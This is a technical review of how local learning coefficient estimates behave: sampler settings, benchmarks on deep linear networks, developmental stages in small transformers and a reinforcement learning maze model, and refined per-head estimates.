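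½ · t r²μ / (1 + t r²μ)

When μ = 1 and t = 10,000, setting r to 1 gives a contribution of 0.49995, almost exactly the true value of 1/2. If r is 0.01, then t r²μ is 1 and the contribution is only 0.25, even though the loss and its LLC are the same in both cases.

The next table shows the calculation for three directions with very different curvatures, again with t = 10,000. Their combined true LLC is 1.5.

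| Radius r | Localization strength γ | μ = 1 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.0001 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 1.245 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.750 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.255 |

Each hundredfold increase in γ lowers the total by about 0.5. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a similar dependence in a real network, where the estimate for a fixed model varied log-linearly with the localization strength. Estimates made with different settings are therefore not comparable.

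Steepness also affects the estimate, but not the LLC. If training raises μ from 0.01 to 1 in a direction that was already curved, λ stays at 1/2 but the middle row's contribution rises from 0.25 to 0.495. The estimates can therefore rise even when the LLC doesn't. When t r²μ is small in every direction, the estimate is approximately ½ t r² times the sum of the curvatures. With the loss that Ji and colleagues use, that sum is the trace of the Fisher information, which researchers can compute without the LLC estimator.

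Some published settings may be near that regime. Hoogland and colleagues found that the standard t of n/log n forced them to use very small steps, so they replaced n with the number of examples in a batch. The value of n/log n is about 72,000 for a million text sequences, but about 22 for their batches of 100. With their localization strength of 100, the formula implies that a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute half of its full value, compared with 0.0014 at the standard t. The formula covers only quadratic losses, but it suggests that their estimates depend mainly on directions with high curvature.

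Sampling at a finite t also causes errors when the loss is not quadratic. The loss u²v² has an LLC of 1/2, but Cai (2026) calculates in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* that a perfect sampler with t = 10,000 and a radius of 2 would return about 0.43. The logarithm in the volume law causes this gap. By Cai's formula, t would have to be around 10⁴¹ for the estimate to be within 0.01 of the true value.

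### Deep linear networks

To test the estimator on a large network, researchers need a network whose LLC they already know. Deep linear networks are the best available test case. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network computes the same function as the product of its matrices. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, which makes the loss landscape highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks.

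Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD estimates with that formula on randomly generated networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million. They ran between 93 and 100 tests in each of the five smaller classes and 54 in the largest, where networks had up to 40 hidden layers. The estimates were close to the theoretical values at every size, though the paper plots the relative errors without giving an average. The estimates were about as accurate when they first trained the network with SGD and then estimated at the solution it found.

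They had to tune the sampler separately for each network size. The step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest, while the chains grew from 10,000 steps to 50,000. Some chains still diverged. They discarded the first 90 percent of every chain as burn-in.

The step size and chain length also limit how far a chain can travel. In a completely flat direction, 50,000 random steps with a variance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ typically move a parameter by about 0.03, while the localization strength of γ = 1 would allow it to move by about 1. In such directions, the chain length rather than γ determines how large a region the sampler explores.

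Furman and Lau also acknowledge that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions, whereas their tests measured the LLC at a randomly chosen one. They were therefore comparing their estimates with a lower bound on the LLC at that solution. They expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were.

In the first of two further checks on small networks, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD, which estimates the loss from small batches, with MALA, which uses the whole dataset at every step. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two samplers gave nearly the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so using small batches made little difference here. SGLD was also much faster on the large datasets.

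The second check used networks with ReLU units, in which dividing one layer's weights by a number and multiplying the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Lau and colleagues varied that number over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant, as it should in theory. But they had set the sampler's steps for each layer by hand to match the rescaling, because plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps.

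### A benchmark with exact answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed the gap in the deep linear tests by using newer mathematics to build solutions whose own LLC is known exactly. One set contains the most degenerate solutions possible, in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The other contains more typical solutions, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because computing the true LLC takes too long in larger ones.

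In tests, SGLD and four other samplers all got the average right at some step size. But with SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. A variant called RMSPropSGLD, which adapts the step size for each parameter, was accurate over a much wider range. Its failures were also easier to notice, because when the steps were too large, its estimates were orders of magnitude above half the parameter count, the highest value an LLC can have.

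Hitchcock and Hoogland then measured single attention heads in a four-layer transformer during training. No true values were available for these heads, so they could compare only the consistency of the estimates. RMSPropSGLD produced consistent curves and SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without any warning sign. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found RMSPropSGLD better than SGLD when using the known values for deep linear networks to choose sampler settings.

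The size of the error depended on how degenerate the solution was. SGLD was accurate on typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient on the most degenerate ones. RMSPropSGLD overestimated it on typical solutions. This is a problem when tracking a training run, because degeneracy changes during training. Both errors would tend to widen the gap between the estimates for more and less degenerate solutions, which could exaggerate a change but would not reverse it.

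The existing proofs that SGLD samples from the right distribution do not apply to deep linear networks with more than one layer. The proofs require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance, but the loss of a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that SGLD's success in their tests is still unexplained.

Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of flatness that a loss can have. At any perfect solution, their LLC is half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In other models the LLC can be lower than that, as it is for w⁴. The benchmark therefore tests samplers on flatness like that of u²v² at the origin, where the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, but not on flatness like that of w⁴.

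### Checkpoints that are not minima

In almost all of these tests, the network was at or near a minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually on a slope, where the LLC isn't defined. The sampler can then find parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative.

Cai works out the effect for a linear loss with slope g. The pull toward the checkpoint stops the samples some way downhill, and the estimate is −t²g²/γ. With t = 10,000 and γ = 100, a slope of 0.01 contributes −100, which cancels the contribution of 200 fully constrained directions.

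To see this in a real run, Cai trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits and sampled around their checkpoints. The usual estimate was about −3,200 after the first epoch (one pass through the data) and did not become positive until the ninth. The steep early rise mostly reflects the networks settling toward a minimum rather than growing complexity.

The choice of baseline still matters later in training. The usual formula subtracts the loss at the checkpoint. Cai also tried subtracting the lowest loss along the sampler's path and, separately, the lowest loss the sampler reached from the final checkpoint. The estimates in this table all use the same sampled paths and are averaged over the five networks.

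| Epoch | Baseline: checkpoint | Baseline: lowest on path | Baseline: lowest from final checkpoint | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

The shape of a curve can depend heavily on the baseline subtracted. Between epochs 40 and 100, the usual estimate rises by almost half, while the estimates with the other two baselines fall. Neither alternative is a better measure of the LLC, because the lowest loss on a noisy path depends partly on luck, and the loss at the final checkpoint reflects everything the network learned later.

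The last two columns don't use the baseline. Toru Imai proved in 2019 that, under suitable conditions, t² times the variance of the loss across samples also converges to λ, and subtracting the same number from every loss doesn't change the variance. However, the loss also varies from batch to batch when the parameters are fixed, and multiplying by t² magnifies that variation. Cai's correction evaluates several batches at each sampled parameter setting, measures how much their losses differ, and subtracts that contribution from the variance.

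On the loss w², with artificial noise added, the uncorrected variance gave an estimate of 6.8 and the corrected variance gave 0.58. The true value is 0.5, and the sampler's finite step size alone should raise the estimate to 0.55. On u²v², the corrected estimate was 0.43, very close to the value Cai had calculated for a perfect sampler.

For the digit networks, the uncorrected variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100, but the corrected variance rose in all five networks. At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5 percent of the uncorrected variance. Cai repeated the comparison at four localization radii, and an early fall and a late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius.

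Even so, Cai does not interpret the corrected curve as the LLC. A slope adds t²g²/γ to the variance and subtracts the same amount from the usual estimate. The late rise disappeared when Cai removed the variation that a straight slope could explain.

Furman and Lau avoided the slope problem differently, by changing the data. At each checkpoint of a deep linear network, they replaced the correct answers with the network's own outputs. The checkpoint then fits the data perfectly, so it is a minimum. They used a task that such networks learn in steps, adding one independent component of the target matrix at a time. The estimate rose at each new step. The training loss showed the same steps, so the estimate wasn't needed to detect them, but the experiment confirms that the estimate can track a known internal change during training.

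Ji and colleagues similarly measure the loss relative to the checkpoint's own predictions. The result measures how tightly the model's current computation constrains its parameters, regardless of whether its answers are right. This is arguably what someone looking for new mechanisms wants to know, but most published curves plot a different quantity.

### Are relative changes enough?

Users of the method generally concede that the absolute values are unreliable but argue that comparisons are still informative. Lau and colleagues argue this using ResNet18, an image classifier whose true LLC is unknown. They kept the sampler settings fixed within each set of experiments and varied one training choice at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over into the next) each gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. They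 repeated each experiment five times and removed the rare runs in which the estimate was negative or the sampler failed.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the argument by counting how often two estimates were in the same order as the true LLCs. RMSPropSGLD and another adaptive sampler ordered the pairs correctly more often than the other samplers, and over a wider range of step sizes. This supports ranking solutions by their estimated LLCs if the sampler is good and the networks are at a minimum. Ranking successive checkpoints of one run is harder because the slope changes along with the degeneracy.

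Hoogland and colleagues reply that their estimates are stable throughout training if the localization is strong enough. They admit it is surprising that the procedure works far from a minimum, and say that explaining why is an open problem. Cai's slope formula suggests part of the answer. At the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, a slope of 0.01 contributes only about −0.0005, compared with −100 in the earlier example, mostly because t is much lower.

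In the quadratic formula, however, lowering t or raising γ shrinks both the error from the slope and the contribution of every gently curved direction. The estimate becomes steadier, but it also becomes less a count of constrained directions and more a measure of steepness. Weak localization causes a different problem in large models. Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each weight in a billion-parameter model by several times its own size.

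Such an estimate may still help detect change, since a new mechanism can make the loss steeper in directions that used to be flat. But it is harder to claim that the curve shows something that simpler measures of curvature would miss.

Researchers still choose the settings largely by whether the sampler behaves well. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026) describes tuning the sampler until it was stable at every checkpoint, and leaves the robustness of that procedure to future work. Stability is necessary, but the quadratic example shows that a stable sampler can return half the true value.

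## Stages found in small transformers

The sampler's settings affect the height of an LLC curve and sometimes its shape, so researchers have to check the curve against changes in the model that they can find by other means. Hoogland and colleagues have done the fullest check of this kind. They estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers, divided each run into stages using only the curve, and then looked for what had changed in the model during each stage.

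### Two models and a rule for placing boundaries

One of the transformers is a language model with about 3.4 million parameters, two attention layers of eight heads each, and no MLPs. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text. To keep the model small, Hoogland and colleagues cut its vocabulary from 50,000 tokens to 5,000.

The other model has 51,717 parameters, includes MLPs, and solves linear regression problems. Each sequence contains up to eight examples, each pairing four random numbers with an answer, which is a weighted sum of the four plus a little noise. The coefficients in that sum stay the same within a sequence but change between sequences, so the model has to infer them from earlier examples to predict well. This is a simple form of in-context learning. The model trained for 500,000 steps.

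To divide a training run into stages, Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates using a Gaussian process. They then calculate the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the step number, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. A stage boundary is a point where this slope is zero, which is easy to locate at a peak or a trough. If the curve levels off partway through a rise or a fall, the slope may not quite reach zero, so they also accept a point where the slope's magnitude is at a local minimum and below a chosen tolerance.

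Of the eight boundaries Hoogland and colleagues found in the two models, four are peaks or troughs and four are pauses, which depend on the tolerance and on the use of logarithmic time. The same slope in logarithmic time is 40 times shallower per step at step 40,000 than at step 1,000, so a fixed tolerance on the slope per step would tend to produce many more pauses late in training. They say that checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing also matter. Once someone has made these choices, a program can place the boundaries without further judgment.

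### The language model

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
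| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No change identified |

To identify what the model learned first, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens, called a bigram, appeared in the training data. The model's predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies around step 900, when their average error was only 0.3 above the lowest possible. The predictions then moved away from those frequencies as the model began to use more of the text.

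Around the same step, the model started to use its positional embedding, the learned numbers that represent each token's position. Setting these numbers to zero had barely affected the predictions before, but now it made them worse. The model also became much better at completing common sequences such as "L/in/ux", which its small vocabulary splits into three tokens. Because any model that uses more context will improve on such sequences, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's loss on them with its loss at the same position in ordinary text.

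The induction circuit formed over the next two stages. From about step 6,500, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. From about step 8,500, two heads in the second layer began to behave as induction heads on random sequences, and the in-context learning score improved. For instance, the model got better at predicting the later tokens of "Dursley" once the name had appeared in the text.

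The order of the stages makes sense, but the size of each change in the LLC estimate is a poor guide to what the model learned. The estimate rose by about 58 over the whole run, and 85 percent of that rise came before the induction circuit began to form. The two stages in which the circuit formed added only 7. The largest rises came when the model was learning bigrams and stock phrases.

The direction of change is also hard to interpret. A new mechanism should raise the LLC, yet the estimate fell while the first half of the circuit formed. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this may be related to interactions between heads, but they did not investigate further. In the final stage, the loss fell almost as much as it had while the induction heads formed, but the LLC estimate hardly changed and none of their metrics showed a significant change.

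A one-layer language model, which cannot normally form induction heads, came closest to the bigram frequencies, began to use position and started to learn common sequences at step 900, just as the two-layer model did. But its LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, whereas the two-layer model's estimate rose over its first 900 steps. The LLC estimate can therefore rise in one model and fall in another during the same kind of learning, although some of the difference could come from the sampler, which used a localization strength of 300 for the one-layer model and 100 for the two-layer model.

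In both models, the fall came shortly before a bump in the loss, so it may be useful as a warning. But it can't be a specific sign of the induction circuit, because one of the models has no induction heads.

### The regression model

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | To predict zero, the best guess without examples |
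| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialization to inputs of typical size |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further specialization, with simpler internal computation |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No change identified |

Like the language model, the regression model first learned the best prediction that ignores context. That prediction is zero for every answer, because the coefficients are as likely to be negative as positive. The model then learned to infer the coefficients from the examples. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also clearly visible in the loss, so finding them didn't require an LLC estimate.

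The two stages after step 40,000 are better evidence for the method. The loss fell by only 0.12 over 280,000 steps, but the LLC estimate fell by about a third of its earlier rise. Over the same period, the model became worse at in-context learning on inputs much larger than usual, while still improving on typical sequences. The average loss doesn't show this because such inputs are extremely rare in the training data.

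Hoogland and colleagues found a possible cause of the fall in the model's normalization layers, which rescale each internal number and multiply it by a learned weight. During these stages, many of the weights shrank to zero, especially in the last normalization layer before the output. The model's output then depended on only a handful of its 64 internal dimensions. When a weight reaches zero, the parameters that act only through it can change without affecting the output.

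The LLC estimates are inexact, but if they were exact, a fall of 56.4 would mean that at least 113 parameters had become free, because a parameter that stops mattering lowers the LLC by at most 1/2. Many of the weights became small without vanishing. Some attention heads also developed fixed patterns that did not depend on the content of the input, which could free more parameters. Hoogland and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture and say that other causes may have contributed. Training had no explicit penalty on large weights, so the simplification must have come from the optimizer or the architecture.

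### Whether the estimate moves first

The stage boundaries in the language model's run would have been hard to place during training, without the later checkpoints. By step 8,500, just before the induction heads appeared, the model's estimated local learning coefficient had risen by 48.9 and then fallen by 1.57. An observer would have had to recognize that fall, about 3 percent of the preceding rise, as the end of one stage and the start of another.

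In the regression model, the LLC estimate plateaued at step 40,000, after most of the change in behavior. In-context learning emerged in the first half of the stage, and by about step 23,000 the model had stopped getting better at using the later examples in a sequence, but the LLC estimate kept rising for another 17,000 steps. The estimate had also plateaued at step 1,000, before in-context learning emerged, but a plateau doesn't indicate what will follow it, and the loss plateaued at the same time.

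The clearest precursor in this work came from a different measurement, the composition score. It shows how well the directions an attention head writes to in the model's internal space match the directions a later head reads from. To compute it, researchers multiply the matrix describing what the later head reads by the matrix describing what the earlier head writes, then divide the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. A high score means that the later head reads much of what the earlier one writes.

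The two heads that later became induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of the second stage, soon after step 900. This was more than 5,000 steps before the previous-token heads took shape and more than 7,000 before the induction heads did. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit formed before outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. They also report that some first-layer heads attended slightly more to the previous token during the same stage, so attention patterns may already have been changing slightly.

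The LLC estimate was rising steeply at the time, perhaps partly because the circuit was beginning to form. But the model was also learning common token sequences, and a single estimate for the whole model can't separate the two effects, which is one reason to estimate the LLC for each head. The composition score also takes much less computation. It requires a few matrix multiplications per pair of heads, while each LLC estimate for this model took 4,000 sampling steps.

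An advantage of the LLC is that researchers can use it without knowing beforehand what mechanism to look for. A composition score is useful to researchers who already suspect that two heads will work together. Even then, the early scores did not pick out the final circuit, because the future induction heads also composed with first-layer heads that later dropped out. Hoogland and colleagues identified the important pairs after the circuit had formed. Testing whether either measure can forecast such a circuit would require making predictions in advance and then scoring them.

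### Repeat runs and the comparison with curvature

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds. All five language models went through the first four stages, including the small dip, so the dip was unlikely to be sampling noise. In three of the five, the final stage split further. The regression models went through all five stages every time, with little variation.

These repeats are good evidence that the curve's shape is reproducible, but weaker evidence about what happens inside each stage, because Hoogland and colleagues interpret the stages only for the main run of each model. A stronger test would check whether the LLC estimate also rises late in a seed that forms its induction heads unusually late.

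The regression model's last stage may not be a stage at all. When the sampling was repeated with different random noise, the estimates of the local learning coefficient had an average standard deviation of 4.2 over training. The estimate rose by only 3.56 in the last stage, so it is unsurprising that the paper found nothing to explain the rise. The paper also says that noise late in the language model's training is too high to support conclusions about further stages.

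For the regression model, the LLC estimates were compared with the trace and the largest curvature of the Hessian. Early in the second stage, the curvature and the LLC estimate rose together, but around step 20,000 the curvature began to fall while the estimate kept rising. Around step 120,000, the curvature started rising again while the estimate was still falling. The curvature marked only one of the four stage boundaries.

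This partly answers the worry that the estimates merely measure steepness, since the two curves should then have moved together. However, the regression model's sampler settings made its estimates relatively sensitive to gentle slopes. By the quadratic formula, a direction needed a curvature of about 0.2 to contribute half of its full value, compared with 4.6 for the language model. Steep directions are therefore more likely to dominate the language model's estimates, and Hoogland and colleagues did not compare the two curves for that model.

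The comparison also favors the LLC because it takes the stage boundaries from the LLC curve and then checks whether the Hessian detects them. The Hessian looks better when judged by the model's behavior. Its curve turns at about step 20,000, close to when the model stopped improving on later examples, at about step 23,000. The LLC curve has no boundary there. This could be a coincidence, but a fair comparison would define the important changes first and then check which measure detects them.

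### Two heads divide the work of sorting

A simpler task makes it easier to see why the LLC estimate might fall as a model improves. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. After writing one number of the sorted list, the model attends to the next larger number in the original list and copies it.

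The model learned to sort within about the first hundred steps, while the loss fell steeply and the LLC estimate rose. Both curves then flattened. During this period, the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, they divided the range between them, each copying its own blocks of numbers. The LLC estimate fell, and the loss on ordinary lists fell again.

Here the fall has a fairly clear interpretation. The heads went from duplicating each other's work to dividing it, and the second arrangement is simpler by this measure. Urdshals and Urdshals repeated the experiment without weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks parameters, and the simplification still happened, so weight decay isn't necessary for it.

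Urdshals and Urdshals also tracked the combined rank of the matrices that describe the heads, which is the number of independent directions those matrices use. The rank began to fall as the division of labor started, and they use this drop to mark the start of the stage. The LLC estimate therefore agrees with a measure calculated directly from the parameters, but in this case it doesn't give an earlier signal.

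The final arrangement depended on the training lists. In the standard lists, neighboring numbers in sorted order are 4.7 apart on average. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained on lists with an average gap of 2.2, the heads again divided the range, this time into more blocks. One head then gradually stopped handling its share of the range and began to suppress copying, which counteracted the other head and made the model's correct answers more confident. Both final arrangements had a lower LLC estimate than the overlapping heads, so an observer could not have used a fall in the estimate to tell which arrangement the model was heading toward.

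### A general method that gives way to a special one

In the regression experiments above, every sequence had new coefficients. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied models that saw only a limited set of coefficients during training. Such a model has two good strategies. It can use ridge regression, a formula that estimates any coefficients from the examples, or it can learn the training set's coefficients and work out which of them best fit the examples.

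With an intermediate number of coefficient sets, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression, then lost this general method and specialized in the sets they had seen. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. The specialized solution fits the training data better but is more complex, so a learner governed by free energy would adopt it later. Their LLC estimates rose as the models specialized, which supports this explanation.

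In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, the LLC fell as the model specialized. The two results are compatible because learning a long list of coefficients requires additional mechanisms, while ignoring unusually large inputs can make some unnecessary. But both models lost some generality, and a monitor that relied on whether the LLC rose or fell would have classified the two events as opposites.

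### Reinforcement learning, where behavior defines the stages

In most of this work, researchers found stages in the LLC curve and then looked for changes to match them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* instead defines the stages by the model's behavior, which makes the evidence easier to judge. The model is a convolutional network, not a transformer. It is trained with reinforcement learning to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid, and earns larger rewards for shorter paths. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random place in the rest.

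With only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, the researchers could calculate the network's exact regret, which is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. They could also compare its choices with several simple policies. Most runs went through three of these:

| Policy | Average LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
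| Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Head straight for the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

A program assigned a checkpoint to a policy if the network's choices were close enough to that policy's, without using the LLC. Across 25 runs, regret dropped sharply at each change of policy while the LLC estimate rose. The researchers had predicted this from an extension of the free energy formula to reinforcement learning. They chose the mix of cheese positions and the reward settings so that as many runs as possible would have both changes, so we can't tell from these runs how common such stages are in general.

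The estimates separate the policies well on average, but a single estimate is less reliable for telling them apart. For example, an estimate of 200 is about one and a half standard deviations from the averages for both the corner policy and the cheese policy. Each estimate also takes a lot of computation, because it uses five chains of 6,000 steps and each step simulates 4,800 episodes, for a total of 144 million episodes per checkpoint.

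The estimate seems to measure more than regret. The researchers compared how much it changed per unit of regret at the two changes of policy. These ratios would be equal on average if the estimate and regret had a linear relationship, but they differed significantly across the 23 runs with all three policies (p ≈ 0.0001). The relationship could still be curved. More convincingly, the estimate also fell gradually during the final policy, when the network's choices and its regret hardly changed. The overall size of the parameters doesn't explain the pattern either, because it rose steadily throughout.

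The researchers also estimated the LLC using only arrangements with the cheese in the top-left corner, where heading for the corner and heading for the cheese both give zero regret. The switch between the two policies was still "frequently visible" as a spike in the LLC estimate or a sudden change in its slope. But the estimates varied much more than in the main experiment, both within and between runs, and the researchers don't report detection or false-positive rates for the switch.

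This result matters because a network that heads for the corner can seem to have learned to find cheese unless someone tests it with the cheese elsewhere. AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralization. An internal measure that changes when the network switches goals, even where performance is perfect, would detect something that tests with the cheese in the corner miss. But it doesn't identify the new goal, and tests with the cheese elsewhere would have revealed the switch when it happened. The experiment supports the idea that the estimate responds to a reorganization inside the network, at least some of the time.

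### Gradual refinement without stages

Some internal structure doesn't develop in stages. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers of about 142,000 parameters to predict letters from a random process with three hidden states. The best predictor keeps track of how likely each hidden state is, and earlier work had found that transformers store these probabilities in their activations, where a linear formula can read them out. Over 10 million training steps, the error of this readout fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, and the prediction loss fell with it. In a single longer run, the readout error began to rise at around 50 million steps and then started to level off, perhaps because the model was settling on a slightly different representation that it could express exactly. Farrugia-Roberts did not estimate the LLC, so the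 LLC curve might still have had plateaus, and the result establishes only a correlation between the representation and performance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every important structure appears at a distinct point in training. A model could gradually refine a dangerous skill for most of its training, and a search for plateaus might miss it.

### Evidence about cause

Hoogland and colleagues first released their paper in February 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They later retitled it to say that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. In the 2025 revision, they replaced "drives" with "and", which fits the evidence better, since they leave it to future work to establish a causal connection.

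The LLC depends on the parameters and the data, so it usually changes when a model's structure does, which is enough to explain why the two change together. For degeneracy to drive development, the optimizer would have to favor some solutions because they are more degenerate. The weights that shrank to zero in the regression model and the division of labor in the sorting model both suggest such a bias. But both could be side effects of how the optimizer moves through the loss landscape, and tracking the LLC during training can't distinguish the two explanations.

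A match in timing also does not tie a particular rise to a particular structure, especially in a stage as long as the language model's second, which lasted from step 900 to step 6,500. A useful control would be to place four boundaries at random and count how many metrics appear to change at them. The reinforcement learning experiment is less open to this objection because the policies came from an independent rule.

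Observing a training run can still rule out some explanations. The composition scores rose well before the induction heads appeared, so the finished heads can't have caused that rise. In the regression model, the LLC estimate changed while the loss barely did, so the estimate doesn't simply track the loss.

Experiments that change the training conditions can identify causes, and some of these studies include them. Urdshals and Urdshals changed the gaps between numbers and got a different arrangement of heads. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers varied the discount factor, which sets how much of the reward the mouse loses with every extra move. With the cheese in the corner half the time, their fitted formula puts the switch from random moves to the corner policy at about step 670 for a discount factor of 0.97 and about step 1,670 for 0.99. The formula was never more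 than 9.1 percent off on the runs they used to fit it, and it doesn't need an LLC estimate. These experiments show that the data and the rewards affect what the model learns and when, but they don't establish what role degeneracy plays.

Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that induction heads formed earlier. Researchers could directly test whether the heads cause the rise in the LLC by estimating it in both versions of the model. If the rise also came earlier in the altered version, they would have good reason to attribute it to the heads. To show that degeneracy drives development, they would need to make one solution more degenerate without changing its loss, and then find that training reaches that solution more often.

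## Measuring single components and single kinds of data

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduces the refined LLC (rLLC) to find out which part of a model, or which kind of text, is responsible for a change in the LLC curve. The rLLC is the LLC measured by varying only one component's parameters, computing the loss on only one kind of text, or both.

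### Definition

Split the parameters into those of one component, such as an attention head, and all the rest, which stay fixed at their checkpoint values. Then choose a kind of text. Let Vol(ε) be the volume of nearby settings of the component whose loss on that text is within ε of the checkpoint's. The definition is

rLLC = −log₂ [Vol(ε/2) / Vol(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero

If halving a small tolerance leaves an eighth of the volume, the rLLC is 3. The rLLC equals the ordinary LLC when it covers all the parameters and uses the training text. The estimator is the same for both, except that for the rLLC the sampler moves only the chosen parameters and draws its batches from the chosen text. Wang and colleagues used an inverse temperature of 30 and a localization strength of 200. These settings make the estimates depend mostly on steep directions, as with Hoogland and colleagues' language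 model.

The rLLCs of a model's components don't add up to its LLC. If the loss is (u + v)², the LLC is 1/2, but u and v each have an rLLC of 1/2. If the loss is u²v² and both parameters are zero, the LLC is 1/2, but each parameter has an rLLC of 0, because the loss stays at zero when only that parameter moves.

A component's rLLC can also change while its own parameters stay the same. In the u²v² example, moving u from 0 to 1 turns the loss into v², which raises the rLLC of v from 0 to 1/2. Similarly, an attention head in a transformer might become more constrained only because a later head has started using its output.

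Restricting the text causes a different problem, because the definition requires the checkpoint to be a minimum of the loss on the chosen text. A model trained on a mixture could usually get better at code by getting worse at everything else, so even a fully trained model is likely not at a minimum for code alone. At these sampler settings, though, a gentle slope in the loss should cause little error.

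### Reading a pair of curves

Wang and colleagues studied the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had identified five developmental stages. It has 16 attention heads, labeled by layer and position, both counted from zero. The two induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7.

At the end of training, these two heads have nearly identical rLLC estimates on general text. On code, the estimate for 1:6 is clearly higher, so changing its parameters harms predictions more than changing the other head's. This suggests that 1:6 specializes in patterns common in code.

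To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. Those for head 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those for head 1:7, as the estimates had suggested.

The code curve for 1:6 also turns and peaks several thousand steps later than the one for 1:7, which suggests that 1:6 formed later. Ablating one head at a time shows how much in-context learning the other supports. With 1:7 ablated, the in-context learning score improved at about the time the code curve for 1:6 peaked, and with 1:6 ablated, it improved at about the time the curve for 1:7 peaked. The whole-model curve had shown the formation of both heads as a single stage.

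Here the refined estimates led to a specific claim that a different method could have refuted. But the peak in each curve came at about the same time as the improvement in behavior, so it didn't signal the improvement in advance.

Measuring the whole model on one kind of text is less informative than also choosing a component. Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of the whole model on children's stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, several human languages and several programming languages. Except for the programming languages, the curves looked like the original one shifted up or down. Curves for physics and economics would have been almost the same, so they would not have shown the model learning the two subjects at different times.

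### How the heads separate into types

To classify the heads independently of the rLLC, Wang and colleagues ablated each one and collected the 1,000 predictions that this worsened most. They found two previous-token heads, the two induction heads, and a current-token head, which attends mainly to the token it is processing. The other 11 mostly help predict multigrams, which are common token sequences that may contain gaps, such as "prevent … from".

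The heads' rLLC curves start out similar and diverge during training. A standard clustering program grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head. In the second layer, the heads that had memorized more multigrams ended with higher rLLC estimates, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets, had lower ones. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a component.

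The match is less impressive than it sounds, because each layer has only eight curves and Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the plots, after standard measures of cluster quality gave no useful guidance. With only two groups in the first layer, the clustering placed one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads.

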